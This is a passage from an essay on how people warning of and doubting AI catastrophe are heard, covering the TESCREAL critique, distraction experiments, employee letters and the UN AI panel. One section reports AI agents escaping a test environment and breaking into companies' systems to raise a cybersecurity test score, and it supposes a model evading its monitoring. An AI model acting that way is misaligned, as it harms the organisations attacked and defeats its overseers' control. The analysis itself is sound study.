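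LeCun may also receive too much credibility on some questions. His work on neural networks makes him an authority on what they can learn, but less of one on whether a few companies will come to control what people read, which is largely a question about politics and markets. If an audience trusts him equally on both, the prize has given him a credibility excess. Hinton, whom many people quote on the other side, benefits in the same way when he forecasts how governments will behave. Contempt from a group of safety researchers is unpleasant for someone in LeCun's position, but it does little damage to his standing as a knower, so it barely meets the fourth requirement, that the speaker be harmed in that capacity.

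Less powerful skeptics have more to lose. For example, a doctoral student funded by a foundation devoted to preventing catastrophe might come to think the main argument fails. Her supervisor could tell her to read more, and she would have difficulty proving that she had read enough. LeCun can publish his doubts and newspapers will report them, but the student may change her topic. A skeptic in Nairobi might face the same contempt as well as prejudice about where she works, and she would have fewer chances to answer it in person. This remains a conjecture, because Field does not break down answers by nationality or rank, and the published UCL table gives no results by country.

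Critics without famous names sometimes get errors corrected. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to predict what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23%, which the institute first reported as if the experts gave the scenario a 23% chance. That is a different claim, since experts who were certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" might think it had almost no chance of being the most popular choice. According to an update in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected both its report and its forum post after critics objected, including the pseudonymous blogger titotal.

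The institute could check that objection by rereading its own question, no matter who had raised the objection. Doubts about the probability of catastrophe are harder to check, so hearers rely more on what they think of the speaker. A pseudonym stops them from judging her by her nationality or sex, but it also hides her qualifications. Cremer and Kemp considered publishing anonymously too, but decided against it because they wanted a community in which authors need not fear having their names on such work. A junior researcher who publishes anonymously also can't list the paper when she applies for her next job.

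## Are people who warn of catastrophe dismissed unfairly?

People who warn about AI sometimes hide their names too. In July 2026, employees of the largest AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. According to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026), 867 people signed by name on the first day and 267 signed anonymously. When people warn openly, others often describe them instead of responding to their arguments.

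### Doomers, cults and science fiction

People use the label "doomer" both for someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain and for someone who gives it a 5% chance and wants more research. Readers therefore can't learn from the label what a speaker believes, let alone what is wrong with that belief. Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, praises a book on eugenics and AI for cutting through "AI hype and doomerism". An essay about discrimination doesn't need to rebut every forecast of extinction, but its readers could easily assume that someone has already rebutted them.

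The philosopher Huw Price's *Big bang, low bar* discusses two earlier examples of such warnings being dismissed. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called stories about existential risk "fearmongering". A week later the *Washington Post* described the danger as "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Price replies that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Every disaster is hypothetical until it happens, so calling this one hypothetical doesn't show whether it is unlikely enough to ignore.

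An institution can reject a warning without wronging the people who give it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords found apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers. But the committee responsible also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, that dangerous capabilities might spread quickly, and that there were no early-warning indicators. People who fear catastrophe may think the committee was wrong, but they can see which of their reasons it accepted.

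Comparing a warning to science fiction is a poor argument against it, since Jules Verne wrote about a voyage to the Moon a century before anyone made one. The comparison with a cult is slightly stronger. If the people who fear catastrophe mostly know one another, read the same authors and depend on the same donors, a hearer should count them as fewer independent voices, but still has to address their argument.

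### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, have made a much fuller case against the outlook behind many of these warnings, which they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism and cosmism favour settling space and creating minds very unlike ours. Singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The rationalists are a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason.

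Gebru and Torres claim that the ideals behind the race to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Julian Huxley, for example, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, sets out this argument. Gebru and Torres think that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices persist in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability.

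They also argue, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), that billionaires have funded these ideas and that the promise of utopia and the fear of apocalypse are two sides of the same view. DAIR cites a donation of $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. *Time* reports that Gebru and her colleagues study the poorly paid workers on whom the industry depends, many of them in the Global South. Gebru says that people who imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved are helping to hide those workers. If she is right, speculation about future machines gets credibility that should go to people who know how companies make today's machines.

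This history doesn't show that the warnings are false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of statistical correlation, which is still sound. But if a forecast ranks all minds on a single scale of intelligence, the history is a reason to check that its author can defend that scale without relying on the assumptions of people who used it to rank races. The money likewise helps explain why so many researchers study extinction, which is a reason to be careful about treating their number as evidence, but it doesn't reveal a mistake in what any of them has written.

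In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres also make the technical argument that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test something as undefined as "AGI" for safety. An expert worried about AI catastrophe could accept nearly all of this. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he thinks nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and Torres supports a moratorium too.

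Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, thinks the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about whether to slow AI down, but both assume that AI will be among the most important influences on the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. People who mostly talk to others who share such assumptions may not notice that the assumptions are controversial. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists fear advanced AI without being transhumanists. Someone who discounts a researcher's forecast because she is an effective altruist, and so presumed to be a transhumanist, has judged her by a group she may not belong to.

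Brennan also says that the real dispute is about facts, since people who expect AI to kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. That is right if the risk is high. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive means an expected 800 million deaths, which is alarming even without counting future generations. If the chance is one in a million, whether to put AI first depends heavily on values that Torres, Cremer and Kemp question. Brennan replies that hardly anyone organises their life around a probability that small.

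### Is the warning an advertisement?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026) reports his claim that there was a high chance that AI could become a superintelligence, escape human control and cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still works at the company, backed him and put the chance of AI causing extinction in the next decade at more than 10%. Seymour calls this kind of statement "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". A product that could end the world must be very powerful, so investors may find the warning attractive.

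Companies do advertise their products' power. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how OpenAI and others revived the term AGI in the 2010s and made it central to their marketing, and quotes Amodei's phrase "geniuses in a data center". Coxon's warning is harder to explain as marketing. He gave up his job, and a September 2026 report by the Indian broadcaster NDTV said he left before his equity in Anthropic had vested. He was not the only one to leave. TechCentral's *'There are no adults in the room'* (2026) describes safety researchers leaving both Anthropic and Google DeepMind with warnings that AI could kill everyone this decade.

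Some companies have also tried to keep their staff quiet. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports an earlier complaint by current and former employees that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. A company would have had little reason to silence frightened employees if it wanted their warnings to serve as advertising.

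The charge is more plausible when an employee speaks with the company's approval, as Seymour says Hubinger did. Anthropic may gain a reputation for candour when a senior researcher publicly admits that it has not solved the problem. But Hubinger's job is to look for weaknesses in the company's safety methods, so he is also well placed to know whether it has. His 10% figure is a forecast, and the company's interest in his candour gives readers a reason to ask what he bases it on, but that interest doesn't show whether the forecast is well founded.

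### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Even a sincere and accurate warning might do harm if it drew attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this charge into steps, each of which needs evidence. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment wouldn't necessarily make anyone neglect biased software. In response to the idea that companies talk about extinction to change the subject, the paper points out that OpenAI's restrictive agreements with its staff covered every kind of harm.

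*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether stories about existential risk distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 from the United States. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

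Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Reading about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose slightly. Participants in the third study considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

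One result in the second study suggests distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so some results were likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third study instead found a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of more than 0.2 points is unlikely among people like its American participants. However, the third study included no Britons, and half of the second study's participants were British.

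The experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They don't show what happens to budgets. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten without giving anything up, but a legislature that holds six hearings on extinction has less time for hearings on automated welfare decisions. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the findings weigh against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Researchers could test that argument by comparing what regulators and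 funders worked on before and after they took up catastrophic risk.

### Laureates, chief executives and employees

The best-known people who warn of catastrophe have little trouble getting a hearing. Price notes that AI's existential risks have been discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called recent misbehaviour by AI models a "warning shot" and said that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei can't plausibly claim a general credibility deficit when legislators repeat his proposal, and neither can Hinton, who now has a Nobel Prize as well as a Turing Award. They may still meet contempt in a particular newspaper or university department, and an official may invite them to speak without believing them.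 But on Byskov's view, people with so much credibility elsewhere have a weak claim to have suffered an injustice.

Employees are in a different position, although the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were not defying their employers. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Even so, almost a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, which may be significant. Some may have feared that signing would hurt their job prospects or that friends would take them for doomers, but others may just dislike publicity.

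The statement is strong evidence that many people who build AI want a way to slow it down, but it doesn't show that every signatory predicts extinction. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories want the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if it ever becomes necessary. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could sign that. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) confirms that all 1,134 original signatories worked for companies building the most advanced models. By akrolsmir's count, 533 of them worked for Anthropic, so their opinions were far from independent.

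Coxon and Hubinger both signed the statement in July, and by September both had gone much further. Employees who do this face a difficulty that laureates and outside critics don't, because their best evidence may be something they saw at work and promised not to reveal. Suppose an engineer watches a model evade its monitoring in an unpublished test. She can tell a journalist that she is alarmed but not why, so he has to rely on her word. If he discounts it because she offers no evidence, he may be judging her fairly on what he knows. The unfairness is structural, since it comes from the agreement that keeps the evidence from him rather than from prejudice.

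### What the 2026 incidents add

Some evidence about how AI agents behave has become public. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that the company had paused its model training. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs, according to MK, and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, two months before the Hugging Face incident.

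These incidents show that AI systems do not always stay where their developers put them. They also show agents pursuing an assigned goal by unauthorised means, as people who fear catastrophe had long predicted. Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. That is rare, but at the same rate a company would see about 21 cases in every million runs. The rate could well be higher or lower in other kinds of work.

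The incidents don't settle whether AI could cause human extinction. People found out what the agents had done, and OpenAI was able to pause its training. Breaking into a company's servers is much easier than overpowering a government, and the agents were pursuing a test score, so their behaviour doesn't show that they would resist being switched off. A security engineer can reasonably conclude that the companies need stronger barriers around their tests. Someone more worried might answer that OpenAI and Anthropic failed to contain their own models despite knowing more about how to do it than almost anyone else.

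People who agree on how strong this evidence is can still reach very different estimates if they started with different ones. If such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that is not, someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 5% should raise it to about 10%, while someone who started at 0.1% should raise it to only about 0.2%.

### Warnings from outside the West

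Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues published a version of this warning in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), 19 months before the Hugging Face incident. They pointed to small signs of trouble, such as an AI system that won a game by exploiting glitches, and argued that more capable systems could do similar things with far worse results. Cecil Abungu is a doctoral student at Cambridge and coordinates the ILINA Program, where two of his co-authors have also worked. Another co-author works at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

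Most of their paper is about dangers that especially affect poorer countries, including lost export industries, deadlier wars, entrenched dictatorships, manipulation and the dominance of Western culture. They count high trust in technology as a vulnerability because it makes people easier to manipulate. The sixth danger is mass death, possibly extinction. They explain that developers cannot yet specify human intentions precisely, and that the people who rate a model's answers during training sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. A model could therefore learn a goal nobody intended, and instrumental convergence could then make it hard to control.

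Abungu and colleagues consider mass death in the Global South particularly unjust if AI was developed in richer countries and mainly benefited them. They also say that extinction would violate the value many ethnic communities there place on caring for future generations. If so, one can care about future people without being a total utilitarian, and critics of longtermism are wrong to treat that concern as peculiar to the techno-utopian approach. However, Abungu and colleagues support the claim with only one example, a 1955 work on communities in southern Africa, and caring for one's descendants is not the same as wanting trillions of people to exist.

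A skeptic would be partly right to say that these authors only repeat what they learned at Cambridge and Oxford. They rely on Ord, Bengio and other familiar authors to explain how a catastrophe would happen, so someone who already knows those arguments shouldn't treat the paper as independent confirmation. But the same caution should apply to a researcher in California who cites the same authors. It doesn't apply to what Abungu and colleagues add about their own subject, such as why a government with few AI specialists cannot protect its people by blocking a dangerous model that anyone can reach through a virtual private network. They recommend that Southern governments appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press Western governments and companies.

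Writing in *The Pioneer*, MK is less alarmed but recommends something similar. He wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, and capability thresholds at which governments would require more tests or a temporary halt. He rejected Coxon's worst-case forecast as a basis for policy, but Coxon could hardly call this an injustice, since MK supports the kind of agreement to slow development that Coxon wanted.

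In less formal settings, other people in Africa have also raised the possibility of losing control of AI. Africanews' *South Africans voice growing concerns over AI's rapid rise* (2026) found members of the public who worried about jobs, safety and AI that might operate beyond human control. In Africanews' *Kenyans weigh AI's promise and risks as technology transforms jobs* (2026), Elisha Odira Abade of the University of Nairobi agrees that irresponsible use of AI could harm humanity, while a cybersecurity expert is more concerned about fraud and deepfakes. For *Could AI threaten humanity?*, Adoyi (2026) asked eight Africans whether AI could threaten humanity, perhaps even kill everyone. Eight people aren't a representative sample, but pollsters have rarely asked people in Africa that question.

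Calling the concern Western can therefore lead hearers to discount people like Abungu. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* uses Fricker's concept of hermeneutical injustice to defend the interests of the Global South, and associates the existential framing with "wealthy parties in the global North". That is a reasonable description of who pays for most of the research, and the paper grants that existential risks should not be dismissed entirely. The description becomes a problem when someone uses it to decide who counts as a genuine Southern voice. A conference organiser who wants an African perspective might choose a speaker who calls extinction a distraction and pass over Abungu because he sounds too much like an Oxford academic. If the organiser kept to that idea of what Africans think after reading Abungu's paper, the choice would begin to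 look like identity prejudice, even if it was well meant.

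## What would a fair hearing require, and does the UN scientific panel provide it?

Fricker's remedy for testimonial injustice begins with the hearer. The conference organiser who passes over Cecil Abungu, for example, could correct the mistake himself if he noticed it.

### Fricker's remedy and Anderson's reply

Later in *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker describes a virtue she calls testimonial justice. A hearer who has it recognises when prejudice may have lowered his estimate of a speaker's credibility, and raises that estimate to where it would otherwise have been. Sometimes this takes deliberate reflection, and sometimes the prejudice fades with familiarity, as when a new neighbour's strong accent puts him off at first but stops mattering once he knows her.

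Fricker gives no formula for how much a hearer should correct for prejudice, and it is easy to get the amount wrong. In the earlier worked example, prejudice left a hearer at about 27% when he should have reached 50%. Suppose he realises this and, out of embarrassment, treats the speaker as if her rates were 95% and 5% instead of 80% and 20%. He then multiplies his odds by 19 and ends at about 83%, which is further from 50% than he was before. Fricker advises a hearer who can't tell how far to correct to hold his judgment more tentatively, suspend it, or look for more evidence.

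Fricker describes a second virtue, hermeneutical justice, for hearing speakers who lack shared terms. A hearer with this virtue allows that what sounds like nonsense may be an attempt to say something for which no good words exist yet, and asks more questions before deciding. What both virtues demand depends on what the hearer could be expected to notice. Fricker does not blame Herbert Greenleaf for silencing Marge Sherwood, because a man of his time had little access to the idea that he might be prejudiced about women's judgment. She also accepts that ending hermeneutical injustice takes political change as well as good listeners.

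Elizabeth Anderson, in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012), thinks this still asks too much of individuals. People seldom know when they are biased, and busy people can't keep up the effort of correcting for it. Many unfair differences in credibility also arise without any prejudice in the hearer. If good schools admit mostly the rich, an employer who reasonably trusts educated speakers will end up trusting the rich more. Anderson compares relying on individual virtue to relying on private charity to end mass poverty. She wants institutions to give decision-makers enough time and hold them to account, and above all to have people from different groups study, work and inquire together as equals.

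Her argument fits the best-documented complaint in the AI dispute, that nobody asks experts outside a few countries for their judgment. Even a virtuous reader cannot give proper weight to survey answers that nobody collected. Once the answers are collected, though, institutions still need people who will weigh them fairly.

### Six requirements

The failures that people in this dispute describe suggest six requirements for anyone who assesses the danger on other people's behalf, though neither philosopher wrote rules for a panel on AI.

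Assessors should ask open questions before they fix their categories. A panel that starts with fixed categories risks contributory injustice, because evidence that fits none of them gets left out or misclassified. An open question, such as "How, if at all, might AI do very great harm?", also lets respondents describe a route to catastrophe that researchers in Oxford haven't considered, or say that they expect none.

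A fair hearing would require separate questions about probabilities and priorities, because people on both sides keep confusing the two. A diplomat who puts development first has stated a priority, so he would still need to be asked how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

When panel members disagree, readers should see the minority's view, the reasons for it and how many members hold it. Otherwise members may learn to keep their doubts to themselves, as some of Cremer and Kemp's colleagues did, and readers may take their silence for agreement. The reasons matter more than the count, because a minister can't evaluate a dissent from a footnote that says only that three members dissented.

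A panel should also state what evidence would change its assessment. On Fricker's account, a prejudiced person resists contrary evidence, and this is hard to detect in people who never said what would count against their view. If a panel wrote that it would worry less if outside testers found no AI agents evading their controls for two years, critics could hold it to that.

A fair hearing requires someone to fund research in places that lack evidence, because hearers cannot judge a study that no one could afford to do. The funding should also cover travel, translation and witnesses' time.

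Finally, assessors should answer objections, since uptake means being answered as well as understood. A body that prints 300 submissions in an annex and replies to none of them hasn't given anyone uptake. Assessors can save time by grouping similar objections and answering each group once.

A fair hearing doesn't require agreement or equal weight for every view. If 38 of 40 members think a claim is well supported, the panel should say so and give the other two members' view a paragraph rather than half the report. An assessor can reject an objection in one sentence if that is enough to show what is wrong with it. Giving a weak argument extra weight because its author comes from Lagos would be a credibility excess, which she could reasonably resent.

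### Eight weeks of listening

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested what happens when people who disagree about AI catastrophe give one another a long and careful hearing (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). It recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about catastrophe and 11 skeptics, most of them "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

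| Group | Members | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 11 | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 11 | 0.1% | 0.12% |

At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

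The two groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The median concerned participant saw a 40% chance, and the median skeptic a 30% chance, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how suddenly serious harm might come. Someone who saw only the figures for 2100 might think the skeptics considered AI safe.

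The experiment shows that people can spend weeks on each other's arguments and hardly change their estimates, so a hearer's unchanged estimate is poor evidence that he didn't listen. It doesn't show how either group would have treated a forecaster in Nairobi. With 22 participants, and specialists mostly on one side and generalists mostly on the other, it also can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of outlook. The estimates are now dated, since the participants made them before the AI agents of 2026 existed.

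Later work has looked for points of agreement rather than a shared number. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint paper by Narayanan and Kapoor and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The two sides agreed, among other things, that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions and that AI companies should be more transparent. They still disagreed about how fast AI will transform the world, but a government could act on the points of agreement before that dispute is settled.

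### How the UN chose its panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is the most ambitious attempt to give the whole world a hearing. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), it has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They write an annual report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Secretary-General had to publish an open call and recommend people for their expertise, with a balance of regions and of men and women. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places.

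The United Nations lists eight of the panel's 40 members under African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. That is a fifth of the panel, close to Africa's share of the world's population, and far more than Africa's single founding seat in the network of safety institutes. The UN lists four members under countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and no other country has more than one.

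The list shows members' countries but not where they work. Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton, and Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, teaches at Dalhousie University in Canada. Working abroad does not make them less African. But the habits of thought that Anderson describes come from workplaces as well as countries, so members from 37 countries may belong to far fewer research communities.

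The panel had to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. It chose Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which the panel's report cites repeatedly, so a minister who finds the same warning in both reports should not count it as two independent opinions.

The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote, according to its record, but voted on the panel's members in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not take part. The American representative, who had asked for the vote, called the panel a "significant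 overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, citing his links to Russian institutions. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, regretted the call for a vote.

No speaker in the UN's summary of the meeting objected that the panel would give catastrophe too much or too little weight. The vote is good evidence that governments in every region, including most American allies, wanted a common assessment, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. The American objection could still matter, because most of the leading models come from American companies and the panel has no power to make them share anything.

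### What the panel could ask, and what it put first

Before the panel met, states in the UN General Assembly limited it to non-military uses of AI. It therefore cannot consider autonomous weapons, which Singh and Vale regard as one of the gravest dangers to people in the Global South. The panel cannot ask about these weapons even when someone, such as a witness in Libya, may know a great deal from having seen them used.

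Otherwise its scope was wide. The preliminary report, which the United Nations published in July 2026, has chapters on science, society, the economy, security, human rights, culture and children, and governance. The panel first met in March and held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Consultation with outsiders was to come afterwards, so they had no formal chance to influence the headings. The variety of the panel's members partly made up for this, since a group that includes a journalist, a philosopher and specialists in African languages will think of more headings than a group of engineers.

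Some critics believe the panel still took too much for granted. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces how official definitions of AI have changed. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". The panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention anyone setting their goals. Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI look like a force of nature and shifts attention from companies' decisions to what machines might do. He sees Bengio's concern with existential risk in this wording.

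Salvaggio's point about wording is fair, but he overstates its effect. The United Nations panel also reports that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from private companies, and that those companies therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The panel lists data annotation, the poorly paid labelling work that Salvaggio finds missing, among the subjects that need more research. This is a brief mention of a large workforce, but anyone who wants to study these workers can cite the panel.

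The panel gathers evidence but makes no recommendations. At its launch, a journalist asked whether this was a mistake, comparing the panel to the climate scientists who spent decades explaining the problem while governments did little. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, co-chair Bengio answered that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that people distort the truth when they mix them. The panel therefore leaves governments to discuss what they want at the Global Dialogue in Geneva and later New York.

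However, choosing what to put in a report also means setting priorities. The panel wrote that it would focus on some of the "most pressing" opportunities and risks, but didn't explain how it had ranked them. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complain that the panel's report emphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and covers existing harms in much less depth. They say this mirrors the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, though they don't doubt those members' integrity. Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

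The complaint about space is doubtful, because the panel wrote at length about deepfakes, children, jobs, surveillance and neglected languages. The complaint about method is stronger. Without an account of how the panel chose its topics, a reader can't tell whether a subject is prominent because forty people judged it important or because the person who drafted the chapter happened to be interested in it. There are also value judgments elsewhere. The panel wrote that the shift to AI agents "demands action", and a press release from the United Nations (2026) quotes Ressa as saying that the risks, including those to "our species", are "too high". Whether a risk is too high depends on what people are willing to accept, even if its size is a scientific question.

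### Catastrophe without a number

The United Nations panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. But it doesn't define a catastrophic outcome. Its first examples are malicious uses by people with little skill, ranging from fraud to biotechnology, though a pandemic would be a far larger disaster than fraud. It also doesn't give a probability, or a range of probabilities from different experts. A minister who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million and another who puts it at 10% could both find support for their views in these passages.

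The economic chapter shows that the panel knows how to present a disagreement. It reports one forecast that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, others that it will raise output by 5% to 7% over the same period, and a scenario in which output grows tenfold while wages collapse. It explains that the forecasters make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and how far it can replace workers. It also cites both an American study that found a 15% relative decline in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI and Danish research that found almost no effect on jobs.

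The panel does not give loss of control the same treatment. In a short passage, it says this risk "grows significantly" as systems gain autonomy, but it cites no study there, though it cites research on deceptive models elsewhere. The passage doesn't set out Narayanan and Kapoor's case that familiar methods can keep people in control, or explain why some panel members might find that case unconvincing. The panel also lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including labour markets, biological and chemical misuse, and the environment. The list omits the probability of losing control of AI, although nobody has a good way to estimate it.

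Many skeptics could fairly say that the panel has not answered them. People who fear catastrophe have a grievance too, because a warning is easy to ignore when it includes no estimate of the size of the risk.

### Broad agreement and missing dissent

The panel says its mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreements, but the resolution that created it does not mention disagreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments left the panel's working methods undefined because they could not agree on them. According to the United Nations, when the General Assembly appointed the members, Britain asked them to decide how to manage differences of opinion and to publish the rules.

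The United Nations panel says in the disclaimer to its report that the content represents a "broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. Its 40 specialists from 37 countries must have disagreed about something, but the panel does not say what, how many members disagreed, or why.

Ressa's account at the launch helps to explain how this happened. She said that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because getting 40 people to agree pushes a text towards the centre, and that the members wrote it in about a month and a half. According to the United Nations transcript, she also called it the minimum they all agreed on, which is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer. If the most contested claims needed the most negotiation, the most worried members probably gave up some of their warnings. The least worried may also have given up some of their doubts,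 so the published text could express as much concern as they have, or more.

Readers disagree about whether this is a fault. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises the panel for reaching so much agreement so quickly, and for putting the Global South at the centre of governance. Tucker and colleagues see the smoothness as a weakness in a body whose value lies in making scientific disputes visible. Agreement across regions is useful to know about, and Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work. If she is right, that is evidence against a neat split between worried experts in the West and unworried experts elsewhere. But the panel could have reported both that agreement and its disagreements in the same document.

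Other bodies have found ways to record dissent. Under the principles set out in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* (2024), the International AI Safety Report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and may note dissenting views. When the advisers can't agree, the chair makes the final decision, under procedures that the UK government has also published. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested that an advisory council add footnotes of dissent to the UN panel's annual report. It would also have let the council change the wording by a two-thirds majority. Footnotes alone seem safer, because letting the council change the wording would have brought politics into the text itself.

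Bengio was more open about scientific disagreement in conversation than the panel was in print. He told journalists that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, which he considers unsupported by the evidence, while others expect rapid progress to continue. According to the United Nations transcript, he added that a plateau would let poorer countries catch up, while continued progress would probably widen the gap. He came close to saying what would change the assessment. In a written version, the panel would name the measurements that would show whether AI had reached a plateau or was still progressing rapidly, and say how far it would revise its view of catastrophic risk in each case.

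### Evidence from places that lack it

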